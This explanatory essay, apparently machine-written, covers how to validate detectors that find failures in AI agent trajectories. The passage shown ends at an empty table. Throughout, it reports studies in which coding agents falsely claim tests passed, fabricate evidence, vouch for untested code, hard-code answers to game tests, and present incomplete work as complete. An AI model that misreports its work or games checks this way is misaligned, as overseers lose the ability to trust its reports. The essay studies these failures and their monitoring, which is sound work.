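# Testing failure detectors on constructed agent trajectories before relying on human ratings

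## What is a failure detector, and what does validating one mean?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser or a command line. It picks an action, gets the result back, and picks the next one until it stops. Engineers call the record of a run a trajectory, transcript or trace. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines it as the complete record of one attempt at a task, including the outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (Mohl, Gardner-Challis et al., 2026) mentions evaluations that use between 100 million and a billion tokens (word fragments) on a single task, which is more than any team of people will read.

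Software does most of the reading of agent trajectories. A failure detector is a program that takes a trajectory and reports whether it contains a particular failure. A detector that runs routinely over many trajectories is called a monitor. Detectors are also commonly called "scanners", "graders" or, when the detector is a language model, "judges".

### A running example

A developer tells a coding agent to fix a bug, run the project's test suite and report the result. The agent edits two files, runs nothing, and then reports that the fix works and all tests pass. A failure mode is a named, defined way for a run to go wrong. Here, it is reporting that tests passed when the agent never ran them.

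This case is easy to check because the trajectory normally contains both the claim, in the final reply, and the evidence against it, a log with no test command. Other failures are harder to check. In an example from Anthropic's guide, an agent tells a customer that the flight is booked. A detector with access only to the trajectory may be unable to check whether the reservation exists in the database.

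Even the convenient case needs a careful definition. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, counts an agent as having run tests if it called a standard test runner or executed a Python script of assertions that writes no file in the repository. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a stricter rule that excludes tests the agent wrote itself. An agent that writes one small assertion script, runs it and announces success has therefore run tests under the first definition but not the second. An agent may also test one version of its code and deliver another. In *AgentSWE* (2026), which sets coding agents to build other agents, GPT-5.6 Sol vouched for a final program that differed from every version it had executed. The running example leaves that case out because something did run, but a team writing a detector has to decide whether to include it.

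How common the failure is depends heavily on where these lines are drawn. It looks rare if it means that the agent ran no tests at all. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) checked 288 work steps by the coding agents Claude Code and Codex CLI and found that the agent ran the test suite before its final message in every one. Under the BOBA rules, 99.7% of runs included some test but only 85.0% included the repository's own suite, so a claim that the whole suite passes would have been unsupported in the other 15.0%.

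Broader definitions catch more cases. Parikh (2026), in *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, compared each agent's final message with its command log and counted runs in which the agent claimed that tests pass without having run any, executed a destructive command without mentioning it, or edited files and then said almost nothing. Gemini CLI did one of these in five of 18 runs and Claude Code in two, while most of the 14 configurations never did. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, looked for any false or unsupported claim in 435 reports from real development sessions and found at least one in 37.24% of them.

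### Three kinds of detector

The simplest detector is a coded rule. For the running example, it might search the log for a test command and the final reply for a phrase like "tests pass", then flag the run if it finds the phrase but not the command. Rules are fast, cost little to run and give the same answer every time, but they are brittle. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a guide by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and several other bodies, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) tried to find agents that refused cybersecurity tasks by searching for "dangerous", "not able" and "sorry". When they read the transcripts, they found clear refusals that contained none of those words. A written rule can also be ambiguous. In an independent re-implementation of the BOBA rules, the share of runs in which the last test passed and the agent then claimed success was 56.3%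 instead of 61.3%.

A trained classifier learns its rule from labelled examples. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied customer-service agents that claim to have completed a task when the database shows otherwise. One of his classifiers is a simple linear model fitted to weighted counts of the words and word pairs in a trajectory. On tasks that were not in its training data, it ranks a random failing run as more suspect than a random successful run about 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse, the figure fell to about 70%, because the classifier had learned a good deal of vocabulary specific to the domain it was trained on.

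The third kind is a language-model judge, a second model that receives the trajectory, a description of the failure and instructions to answer in a fixed form. A judge can handle phrasing that no programmer anticipated, which matters for the running example because agents can say that the tests passed in many ways. But Dubois and colleagues report that some judges start performing the task in the transcript instead of grading it, and that some cite content that isn't in the transcript.

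On Advani's customer-service runs, no judge scored above 65% on the same ranking measure with any prompt he tried. He attributes this to the judges treating a confident closing message as evidence that the task was completed. His five judges were models such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current ones, so the result may be a poor guide to how a judge built today would perform. Yang and colleagues built their judge on GPT-6 Astra and gave it a taxonomy of the ways work reports go wrong. It scored 93.06% on macro-F1, a summary score that gives faithful and unfaithful reports equal weight. The same model scored about 13 points lower when given only a one-line request to find unfaithful claims. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so they do not contradict each other, but together they make it hard to generalize about LLM judges. A team therefore has to validate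 a specific model and prompt on a specific failure mode.

### What rests on the verdicts

Anthropic recommends running automated evaluations on every agent change and model upgrade, as a first line of defence before launch. A detector used this way can block or allow a release. After launch, its verdicts may determine which few runs a person reviews. In research, verdicts affect how a benchmark score should be interpreted. Dubois and colleagues looked for refusals because their agents had performed unexpectedly badly, and an agent that refuses a task may still be able to do it. Verdicts can also be used in training. Yang and colleagues warn that if an evaluator credits claims of success without checking the log, training on its scores may teach the agent to claim success.

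Different mistakes are acceptable in each of these uses. A detector whose flags are wrong half the time can still save a lot of work if a person will read every flagged run, but it would be nearly useless as an automatic block on releases. A single overall score for the detector is therefore not enough, and it helps to separate the ways it can be right or wrong.

### Verdict against truth

Suppose a detector for the running example goes through 1,000 trajectories, of which 100 contain the failure. The numbers are invented.

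| | Failure present | Failure absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector flags the run | 80 (true positives) | 45 (false positives) | 125 |
| Detector leaves it unflagged | 20 (false negatives) | 855 (true negatives) | 875 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of trajectories that contain the failure, here 10%. Sensitivity, often called recall, is the share of failing trajectories that the detector flags, 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of acceptable trajectories that it does not flag, 855 of 900, or 95%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, 80 of 125, or 64%.

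Sensitivity and specificity each come from a single column of the table, so changing the mix of failing and acceptable runs does not by itself alter them. Precision comes from a row, and it does depend on the mix:

precision = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

If the agent improves until only 20 runs in 1,000 contain the failure, the same detector catches 16 of the 20 and raises 49 false alarms among the other 980. Its precision drops from 64% to about 25%. Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is not a useful measure here, because a detector that never flags anything would score 98%, higher than this detector's 94.7%.

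This happens with real detectors too. One of the four scanners that Mohl and colleagues built looks for benchmark runs in which broken tools spoiled the test. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, its precision was only roughly one in six, even though its sensitivity was 0.74 and its specificity was 0.89. The precision figure is calculated from the scanner's sensitivity and its F1 score of 0.27, which is the harmonic mean of precision and sensitivity.

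All such figures are estimates from samples. A 95% interval is a range computed by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the sampling. If the detector catches 80 of 100 failing runs, the interval for its sensitivity is about 71% to 87%. If it catches 8 of 10, the interval is about 49% to 94%. The width can determine whether a detector is usable. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) tested a judge that raised no false alarms on 100 correct runs, which gives a 95% interval for the false-alarm rate that extends to 3.6%. The paper calculates that if 5% of real traffic were faulty, the judge's precision would be 1.00 at the observed rate and 0.55 at the top of that interval.

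High sensitivity can also mislead, since a detector that flags everything has a sensitivity of 100%. The same detector would score zero on specificity and on Mohammadi's paired discrimination, which subtracts the flag rate on correct runs from the flag rate on faulty versions of the same runs.

### Three questions under one word

To fill in the table, we need to know which column each trajectory belongs in, and that knowledge has to come from outside the detector. People call several ways of getting it "validation," and we learn something different from each.

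Constructed trajectories test whether the detector works at all on plain cases. Someone has written, edited or elicited each one so that the presence or absence of the failure is known in advance. A constructed trajectory stored with its expected verdict is called a fixture. For the running example, a positive fixture could be a short run with an edit, no test command and a closing claim that all tests pass. A negative fixture could be the same run with the test command and its passing output restored. A detector that gets these two wrong has a basic fault, perhaps a parser that drops the tool calls or a prompt with the labels reversed. This kind of quick check is called a smoke test. Ten correct verdicts on ten fixtures give no estimate of the error rate on real runs, because the fixtures are not a sample of real runs.

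One part of validation is checking whether the detector agrees with competent people on real cases. This requires a human-rated sample, meaning real trajectories that people have read and labelled, preferably without seeing the detector's output. Agreement among the raters also matters, and researchers often report it as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Dubois and colleagues advise choosing a sample that covers every category and includes extra cases near the decision threshold. That is sensible if the aim is to find where the detector and people disagree, but it makes the sample unlike ordinary traffic. The labels can also be wrong. Mohl and colleagues warn that their own graders may have missed violations in long transcripts full of hard-to-read code.

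Estimating how often the detector errs in use requires a sample that represents the runs it will actually meet, in roughly the proportions in which it will meet them. A random sample does this, but it contains few violations when violations are rare. Mohl and colleagues therefore oversampled flagged transcripts and weighted each transcript by the inverse of its chance of selection, so a transcript from a group in which graders read one in ten counted as ten. With this weighting, the same human labels can be used both to compare the detector with people and to estimate its error rates, provided that someone recorded how the transcripts were chosen. The estimates also go out of date. Dubois and colleagues want the whole setup validated again whenever the model behind a judge changes, and a new agent or a new kind of task may shift the error rates as well.

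The thesis is that a team should test a detector on fixtures first, repair it until it gives the expected verdicts, and only then ask people to rate real runs. This doesn't imply that fixtures can replace the ratings. The thesis depends on three assumptions that could be false: that fixtures take little work compared with labels, that they expose faults detectors really have, and that a team can define the failure well enough to build a fixture before reading many real trajectories. There is already some reason for caution about the last assumption, because Dubois and colleagues have researchers read transcripts by hand before building any detector, and this reading showed them how varied refusals are.

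## Why not start with a sample of runs rated by people?

A team with a new detector could skip fixtures altogether. It could draw a few hundred runs from its logs, ask experts to label them, and count how often the detector gives the same answer. The runs would be real, so nobody would have to ask whether an invented trajectory resembles one. The argument for starting with fixtures instead has four premises:

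1. Many of the failures that matter are rare, so a random sample that a team can afford to label will contain very few of them.
2. When a detector and a rater disagree about a real run, either of them may be wrong, whereas a fixture comes with its answer.
3. People miss subtle failures, so a detector that agrees with them may have the same blind spots.
4. A few fixtures can expose a broken prompt, a broken parser or a truncated input before experts spend any time on labelling.

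The argument for testing on constructed trajectories before using human ratings depends mainly on failures being rare. The other premises are true, but each supports this order less firmly than it first appears to.

### What 200 random runs contain

Suppose people label 200 runs chosen at random. If 2% of all runs contain the failure, the sample will contain four cases on average. If only 0.5% do, it will contain one on average, and the chance that it contains none is 0.995^200, or about 37%. A team whose sample contains none has paid for 200 labels but cannot estimate the detector's sensitivity from them.

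If a sample of 200 rated runs contains four failures and the detector catches three, its observed sensitivity is 75%, but the exact binomial 95% interval runs from about 19% to 99%. The detector could miss four failures in five or almost none. The same ratings are much more useful for measuring false alarms, since the other 196 runs are acceptable.

A sample with 50 failures would be enough for a rough estimate of how often the detector catches them. If it catches 40 of the 50, the interval is about 67% to 89%. The table shows how many runs people would have to read to find 50 failures, and how long that would take at ten minutes a run.

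| Prevalence | Expected cases in 200 runs | Chance of no cases in 200 runs | Runs needed for about 50 cases | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20 | practically zero | 500 | 83 hours |
| 2% | 4 | 2% | 2,500 | 417 hours |
| 0.5% | 1 | 37% | 10,000 | 1,667 hours |
| 0.01% | 0.02 | 98% | 500,000 | 83,333 hours |

Ten minutes is a fairly low figure. Reviewers in *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), a study of hallucinations in industrial multi-agent systems, took 8 to 12 minutes per trajectory. In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) report about 20 minutes for customer-service runs and 30 for data-science runs, even though their annotators only had to check errors that a model had already flagged. They also cite an estimate of about two hours for a run on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs.

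Some failures are too rare for a random sample to measure. OpenAI monitors the coding agents its staff use. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts in five months, out of tens of millions of trajectories, or fewer than one in 10,000. Many of these alerts came from staff deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and no real conversation triggered the highest severity level. Alerts are not the same as failures, and the monitor may have missed some failures.

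Other failures are common. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found that agents reached their answers without doing the work in roughly one in eight runs by the Claude models Opus and Sonnet, and in half of the runs by GPT-Sol. At one in eight, 200 random runs would contain about 25 cases, enough to separate a good detector from a poor one. When a failure is this common, rarity is little reason to put off human ratings. But a team often doesn't know how common a failure is until it has read some runs, and the failure may become rarer as the agent improves.

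### When the detector and the rater disagree

When the detector flags a run that the rater passes, somebody has to find out which of them is wrong. *Human Interventions as Labels* (2026) compared automated overseers with human annotators. In three blind verdicts, one annotator meant yes but pressed no. The researchers confirmed these mistakes and corrected them. Without that check, the overseers would have been judged partly against three wrong verdicts.

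Detectors also make mistakes, and some of these are systematic. In *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026), when an agent reported another agent's error, the judge treated it as the reporting agent's own. *Beyond Final Answers* found a similar confusion when an agent that only reported a failed tool call received the label "factual hallucination."

This can be exposed by a near miss, a negative fixture that resembles the failure but shows acceptable behaviour. For the teammate problem, one agent might claim that a file has 40 rows, and a second agent might count them and reply that the first was wrong and there are 38. If the judge flags the second agent, the judge has made a mistake, and nobody needs to adjudicate.

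However, a fixture's label is only as reliable as the definition behind it. If a run contains only one small assertion script, the labeler has to decide whether that counts as running the tests, and another expert may disagree. With fixtures, the team has that argument earlier and about a short run that everyone can read. Plain cases may cause no argument at all. But fixtures won't settle how to label the real runs that competent people disagree about.

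### Failures that people miss

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures* (2026), a software engineer looked for the mistake in 40 agent runs without knowing that 30 had failed and 10 were decoys that had succeeded. The engineer flagged only one decoy but answered "no mistake" on 7 of the 30 failures. Those seven answers may not all be oversights, because a run can perhaps fail without any single step that a careful reader would call a mistake. The result also comes from only one annotator.

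The study also contains an example of a shared blind spot. The engineer agreed most with Claude Opus 5.5, which gave exactly the same answer on 15 of the 30 failed runs. The researchers had separately estimated the agent's chance of success at different points in each run and used these estimates to identify a decisive interval. Only 2 of the engineer's 23 labels fell inside that interval, and only one of Opus's did. If agreement with the engineer had been the only test, Opus would have looked like the best judge in the study, even though both Opus and the engineer nearly always placed the mistake outside the decisive interval.

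An older experiment with short pieces of code supports the same conclusion. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), human contractors caught far fewer deliberately inserted bugs than model critics did, although the median task took them 50 minutes. Some contractors lacked the knowledge that a task required, and the paper states that they don't represent the best that people can do. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, makes the general point that if employees notice only obvious cases, outsiders learn little from the fact that a monitor flagged every case the employees flagged.

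The bug experiment shows how constructing failures avoids this problem. Whoever inserts a bug knows where it is, so researchers can count misses that no reviewer would have noticed. This is a good reason to use fixtures, but not necessarily to use them first. A team could just as well collect human ratings and then use constructed failures to look for what the raters overlooked.

### Cheap faults and expensive readers

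A parser extracts the verdict from a language-model judge's reply, and it needs a rule for replies it can't read. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026), a study of judges that graded coding agents' patches, recorded unreadable verdicts as negative. This did no harm because only one verdict among thousands was unreadable. But a failure detector with the same rule and a badly broken parser would report "no failure" for every run.

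If the failure is rare, the team may not notice that a detector is broken, since a working one would also flag nothing in most samples of ten or twenty runs. One positive fixture, a run built to contain the failure, would expose the problem, because a detector that doesn't flag that run must be wrong. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports a real gate that flagged none of 100 rounds of conversation because nobody had connected it to the judge's quality scores.

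To detect truncated input, at least one fixture has to be about as long as a real run, with the decisive evidence in the part that truncation might remove. Failed runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of search agents, average 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. If software cuts a run of that length to fit a limit, the judge may never receive the final reply. A fixture of six messages would pass through intact, so it would not expose the problem.

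Running these checks costs very little. In the study that found the teammate-error problem, re-scoring the data took 5,757 model calls and cost US$2.71. The researchers had also selected 120 outputs for a person to label but had not yet collected those labels when they wrote up the result. Most of the work in using fixtures is writing them and checking that they are right.

Still, the premise about cost is weaker if raters label runs without seeing the detector's output, because a broken parser then doesn't invalidate their labels. The team can repair the parser, run the detector again and compare the new verdicts with the same labels.

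More work is wasted when people grade the detector's output itself. Annotators for *Counsel* decided whether each flag, together with the judge's explanation, was right. A new prompt would produce new flags and explanations, which someone would also have to grade. Blind labels can also lose their value if a team keeps debugging against them, because each fix made in response to a labelled run makes the detector's score on that sample a less reliable guide to its performance on new runs. The team could keep some positive cases in reserve if it had hundreds, but not if it had only four, so the premise about cost relies on the premise about rarity.

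### Reading real runs comes before both

Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Frequently Asked Questions (And Answers) About AI Evals*, would object to starting with fixtures. Their guide grew out of a course they taught to more than 700 engineers and product managers. They generally advise writing evaluators "for errors you discover, not errors you imagine," because a language model can go wrong in more ways than anyone can predict.

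Husain and Shankar begin with error analysis. An expert in the product's subject reads real runs and writes free-form notes about what went wrong. The expert then groups the notes into categories, counts the runs in each, and keeps reading until no new kinds of failure appear. As a rule of thumb, this takes at least 100 runs. The team then decides which failures deserve an automatic detector. Husain and Shankar allow an exception for constraints that a team can state exactly in advance, such as never mentioning a competitor. They describe their advice as sharp opinions about what works in most cases. It draws on experience with many projects, but they don't offer a controlled comparison with other approaches.

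Some direct evidence supports the worry behind their rule. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that proposes criteria for a model's outputs, has the user grade some outputs as good or bad, and selects the automatic checks that best match the grades. The task was to extract well-known entities from tweets. Participants needed criteria before they could grade, but they kept revising them as they graded, which the researchers named criteria drift.

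The drift took two forms. Participants added criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and they reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people began by rejecting any answer containing an entity that wasn't a proper noun. After seeing more answers, both wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns. Some participants went back to change earlier grades, and one said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have ended the drift, because the criteria depended on the particular outputs people had seen.

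This was a small study that used GPT-3.5-Turbo and short texts rather than agent runs, with sessions of up to 40 minutes. Agent runs are longer and more complicated, but there is no obvious reason why that would make criteria easier to settle in advance.

The objection holds against a team that knows little about its agent and starts by writing fixtures for failures it has imagined. Somebody has to read real runs first, to find out which failures occur and to define them. But criteria drift is a reason not to use rated runs to measure the detector too early. A rater who moves from "all" to "most" halfway through a sample has graded it by two standards, and no detector can match both. One of the practitioners admitted to giving some bad grades for consistency, without believing that the outputs were bad.

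An expert's notes on 100 runs can't simply be used as 100 labels, because the notes may leave out some failures. Husain and Shankar recommend that beginners note only the first failure in each run, since early errors often cause later ones. If an agent calls the wrong tool at step three and falsely claims at the end that the tests passed, the note may mention only the tool call. A run therefore isn't a negative example just because it has no note about tests. The failures that the expert did write down are the best models for fixtures.

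Error analysis can also miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 0.5% of runs, there is a 61% chance that 100 random runs contain no example of it. A team that worries about an agent deleting a customer's database can't reasonably wait for that to appear in its logs, so it has to imagine the failure in advance. When reading random runs turns up few problems, Husain and Shankar suggest stress-testing the system with queries written to find out whether it breaks its rules. This is already a step towards constructing failures on purpose, so the two positions are closer than the slogan suggests.

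### Letting the detector choose the runs

Enriched sampling is probably the best alternative to fixtures. The team looks for runs that are more likely to contain failures instead of drawing runs at random. Husain and Shankar suggest sorting runs by length, delay or number of tool calls and reading the extremes. They also recommend starting with runs that drew complaints, grouping similar queries and reading more from the small groups, and prioritizing runs that automated evaluators have flagged. In the running example, a team could pull every run whose final reply mentions tests but whose log contains no obvious test command. If one in five of those contained the failure, people would need to read about 250 runs to find 50 real cases, compared with 10,000 runs drawn at random.

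However, the sample then depends on how the team searched, and this problem is worst when the team searches with the detector under test. If 50 of 10,000 runs contain the failure, and the detector flags 100 runs, 30 of them correctly, its sensitivity is 60%. People who rate only the flagged runs will find the 30 failures it caught but not the 20 it missed, so its sensitivity will appear to be 100%. They will still measure its precision correctly, at 30%.

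*Counsel* has this limitation, as Pisupati and colleagues acknowledge. To save time, their annotators reviewed only trajectories in which at least one judge had flagged an error. The data can therefore be used to estimate a judge's precision but not its sensitivity, the share of all errors that it found. The researchers could still compare judges with each other. On the data-science tasks, annotators fully endorsed 33 of one judge's flags and 19 of another's. Since both judges faced the same unknown number of errors, the researchers could conclude that the first found about 74% more.

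How many failures a sample misses depends on the detector that selects it. On his customer-service runs, Advani compared the runs that his trained classifier and his best language-model judge ranked as most suspicious. The top tenth of the classifier's list contained 72% of the false claims of success, while the top tenth of the judge's list contained 13%. A random tenth of the runs would be expected to contain 10%. A team that used this judge to choose runs for rating would have to read almost as many runs as with a random sample to find the same number of false claims, and its sample would be biased.

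Simple filters can also hide failures. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark for reward hacking (passing tests by cheating), found models that hard-coded answers and still failed the visible tests. In many of these cases, the model went on to attempt a legitimate solution. A study that discarded every run with failing tests would miss these cases. *EvilGenie* assumes some samples are clean without checking them, so it gives only a lower bound on how often models cheat.

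Even when people read the whole run, a model can influence where they look. For *SearchAuditor*, Claude Opus 4.6 proposed regions that might contain errors, and an annotator then checked, corrected or discarded each proposal. The researchers chose a model they weren't evaluating so that no evaluated model would help produce the labels it was scored against. But an annotator may still overlook an error that Claude didn't propose.

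The standard remedy is to include some runs at random, regardless of whether the detector flagged them. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) recommends auditing a random sample in which every run has a known chance of selection. This permits the weighting that Mohl and colleagues used, which removes the bias but not the effect of rarity. In the example above, suppose raters also read 200 of the 9,900 runs that the detector cleared. About two times in three they will find none of the 20 missed failures, and estimated sensitivity will still be 100%. If they find one, it will count as about 50 missed failures, and the estimate will fall to 38%, well below the true figure of 60%.

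*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* used inserted faults to test how often its detector missed gamed runs. The researchers had checked by hand every run that the detector flagged as gamed, and confirmed all 14 verdicts for Sonnet and all 49 for GPT-Sol. But this check couldn't show how many gamed runs the detector had missed, so they inserted the correct answer into runs it had cleared. The detector flagged 36 of the 38 runs in which nothing accounted for the answer, and 2 of the 45 in which executed code had produced it. It may perform differently on natural faults, but the researchers got these figures without having to search thousands of cleared runs.

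A team that wants its detector to pick the runs for rating also needs a working detector. If a broken parser makes every verdict negative, the team will have no flagged runs to send to the raters.

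## How are constructed trajectories made, and how are their labels checked?

A fixture must be labeled correctly, and it must not have incidental features that give the label away. If every faulty run in a set of fixtures is short, a detector could score perfectly by flagging short runs, without recognizing the failure.

A team usually constructs a trajectory by writing it by hand, replaying a correct run with one step changed, having a language model edit the log of a correct run, inserting faults into a multi-agent system while it works, or copying a real incident. The methods differ mainly in whether a person or model invents the part of the log after the fault, or a real environment produces it.

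### Writing by hand

The author picks a failure mode and writes out the whole run, from the request through every message, tool call and tool result to the final reply, in the logging software's format. The author then stores the expected verdict with a sentence explaining it.

This gives the author complete control, which is useful for smoke tests. It also works for failures that nobody has seen yet or wants to cause, such as an agent deleting a customer's database.

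Tool results are the weak point of handwritten trajectories, because people are bad at imitating software. A file may have 40 lines at one step and 60 at the next, with no edit in between. A judge might flag the run for that inconsistency, and the team would wrongly count this as a success. Pasting in output from real runs avoids most of these mistakes, but a handwritten run will still be shorter and tidier than the agent's usual ones.

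### Changing one step and replaying the run

Suppose a coding agent fixed a bug, ran the tests, listed the project's files and reported that all tests pass. To turn this into a positive fixture, software starts a fresh copy of the project, reruns the agent's recorded actions in order, except the test command, and replaces the old outputs with the new ones.

The replay matters because running the tests can change the file listing. If the test runner writes a coverage report to the project folder, the original listing includes that report and the replayed listing doesn't. Simply deleting the test command from the log would leave the report in the listing as evidence that the tests had run.

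Replay guarantees that the tool results after the fault are the ones the environment really returns. Mohammadi's injector works this way, so a call with an invented product code gets a real lookup error. However, the agent's recorded replies may no longer fit the changed run. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the tool refunded one amount while the reply stated another, which gave a judge that read the steps a second clue. If the agent instead continues live from the changed step, its replies will fit, but it may undo the fault, for example by noticing that it has no test results and running the tests after all.

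Replay also assumes that the environment behaves the same way twice. *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation* (2026) examines how randomness and hidden state can break this assumption in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps. *VERSE* (2026), a system for improving the software around an agent, starts each replay from a fresh container holding the task's original code. Before inserting a fault, it replays the unmodified run once and continues only if the replay still solves the task. This check is a sensible minimum, but a replay can solve the task while printing different output, and a failure detector reads that output. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (2026) surveys studies that manipulate an agent's history and finds that none reports the measured replay agreement its conclusions require.

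One remedy is a placebo, meaning a replay with nothing changed. According to *Replay Fidelity*, *ReplayRCA* (2026) compares each changed action with a replay of the original action from the same restored state. A team making fixtures can replay the correct run as well as the changed one, and store that replay as the clean parent. Systematic artifacts of the replay setup should then appear in both members of the pair.

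*AgenTracer* (2025) inserts faults into successful runs and also corrects steps in failed runs to find the step that decided the outcome. The two methods together produced more than 2,000 labelled runs. A team that has a real failure can use correction to produce an acceptable run to compare it with.

### Asking a language model for a small edit

Many production logs can't be replayed, perhaps because the customer database has changed or a website has disappeared. A language model can edit the log instead. The team gives the model a correct run, the definition of the failure and an instruction to change as little as possible. The model typically corrupts an argument in a tool call, swaps one tool for another, adds a call that never happened or deletes a step. Software then compares the original and edited logs line by line and rejects the edit if it changes anything outside the chosen steps.

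This takes little effort and works on almost any log. The comparison guarantees that the rest of the run is unchanged. The main problem is that the rest of the run may need to change. For example, if the model alters the order number in a lookup but leaves the old result in place, the log contains a response that no database would have given for that order number.

The run may also still be acceptable after the edit. If the agent ran the tests twice after its last change to the code, deleting one of those commands doesn't create a failure. A model making the edit may instead make the failure too obvious, such as by having the agent announce that it will skip the tests and pretend they passed. The label is then correct, but the failure is far easier to detect than most real ones.

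### Inserting faults into a running multi-agent system

In a multi-agent system, several language-model agents divide a task and pass messages to each other. In *AEGIS*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made 9,533 faulty trajectories from six such systems working on mathematics, coding, science and general-assistant tasks.

They first ran each system with as little randomness as possible and kept the runs that reached a correct answer. For each of these runs, they drew up several plans. Each plan specified which agents to corrupt and the errors each should make, chosen from 14 types that other researchers had derived from more than 150 real failure traces. They then ran the system again. On each targeted agent's turn, a separate language model, the manipulator, either altered the agent's input or replaced its output. On a coding task, for example, it might introduce an infinite loop. They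 added a run to the dataset only if the system now failed, and they used the plan as its label.

The same system had solved the same task without interference, so the interference probably caused the failure. It is less certain that every planned error appears in the log. The runs contain about 2.6 planned errors on average, and in one four-agent system the manipulator targeted 3.6 agents per run. An agent with an altered input might ignore the alteration and behave correctly, while another agent's mistake causes the run to fail. The label would still list an error for both agents, although Kong and colleagues later refined the labels for systems whose structure changes during a run.

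They also checked the labels against the judgments of three experts, who read 100 of the runs without seeing the labels and named the root-cause error in each. The experts' agreement with one another was 0.85 on Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two raters, and the labels' average agreement with the experts was 0.81. This is strong evidence that the labels usually capture the main error, but weaker evidence about the other errors in each plan, because the experts were looking for only one.

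Requiring the system to fail also leaves many inserted faults out of the dataset. In the most fragile system, 76.5% of planned insertions led to failure, but in the most robust one only 34.1% did. Leaving out the rest is reasonable for research into why systems fail, but it would be a mistake in the running example, where the detector should also catch an agent that fixes the bug correctly but lies about the tests.

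In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare matched runs with and without an inserted error, and note that later agents may adopt the error, revise it or reject it. If one agent gives a false sales figure and another agent corrects it, the run is positive for "an agent stated a false figure" and negative for "the final answer is wrong." The plan's writer must decide which of these the fixture tests.

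### Copying incidents and staging them

A team can also start from a real failure. It takes the log, removes private data, cuts the parts unrelated to the failure and records the verdict. Because the failure happened, the team knows that an agent can behave this way.

Published studies offer some material. Yang and colleagues describe two of them. Tang and colleagues studied problems that developers raised in conversations with coding agents, including agents' claims to have done things they hadn't. Hasan and Biswas, drawing partly on incidents reported on GitHub, found fabricated evidence and false assurances. In *AgentSWE*, Qwen3.6 called the web-research agent it had built complete and validated, with every citation resolving, one round after receiving feedback that no citations matched. Also in *AgentSWE*, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reported that two tasks had stayed at zero in every round, although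 its own records showed scores of 36 and 22 for one of them.

Incidents are also biased, because someone had to notice them. Tang and colleagues identified reporting problems from developers' corrections and complaints, so they would have missed any false claim that the developer believed. Fixtures copied from such cases probably over-represent failures that are easy to spot.

Shortening a log can also remove the agent's mistake. *VERSE* shortens failed runs automatically and accepts a shorter version only if it fails the same tests as the full run when replayed. But 5 of the 235 versions it accepted contained none of the agent's own edits, so failing the same tests doesn't prove that the agent's mistake is still in the log.

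A sixth source is an agent instructed to misbehave. A team could tell a coding agent to skip the tests and claim that they passed, then save the run without that instruction. The environment produces all the tool results, and a model writes all the messages. But the agent may refuse or run the tests anyway, so the instruction doesn't determine the label, and somebody has to check what the agent did. The agent may also exaggerate the misbehavior so much that any judge would notice it.

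*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) collects failures without such instructions. It gives coding agents long but feasible file reviews, with no broken tools or withheld files, and measures how often an agent leaves files unread and then presents the review as complete. Failures collected this way should be more natural than staged ones, but researchers can't decide in advance how many they will get or what the failures will look like.

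### Why acceptable runs matter as much as failures

Negatives, the trajectories without failures, need careful work too. Most real runs are acceptable, so even a small false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct flags.

A set of fixtures needs three kinds of negative. The clean parent is the correct run that was altered to make a positive. Since the two differ only in the fault, a detector that flags both isn't responding to the fault. Ordinary correct runs come from other tasks and contain the dead ends and odd phrasing of normal work, which a detector might mistake for failure. Near misses, which come close to failing but don't, test whether the detector can tell acceptable behavior from failure when the two are similar.

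*ProbeAgent* (Huang, Ma et al., 2026) builds near misses into the definition of a failure mode. Its software groups agents' failures by cause and has a language model describe each group. It accepts only descriptions that cover every failure in the group and exclude the most similar failures outside it. For example, "Stops after computing without delivering the required file" shouldn't cover an agent that tried to save the file and got an error, even though the file is missing in both cases. For 29 of 565 groups, the software found no description that met both conditions. If a team can't write a convincing near miss for its own failure mode, its definition may also fail to separate that failure from similar ones.

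### A set for the running example

In the running example, the failure is that the agent claims the tests passed when it never ran them. Testing a detector for this failure needs two negatives, one in which the agent never ran the tests but doesn't claim they passed, and one in which it makes the claim after running them. If either negative were missing, a detector could ignore one of the two conditions and still get every verdict right.

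Suppose the bug is in the handling of leap years. All the fixtures in this table except the last have the same request and the same two code edits.

| Fixture | Testing in the log | Final reply | Expected verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
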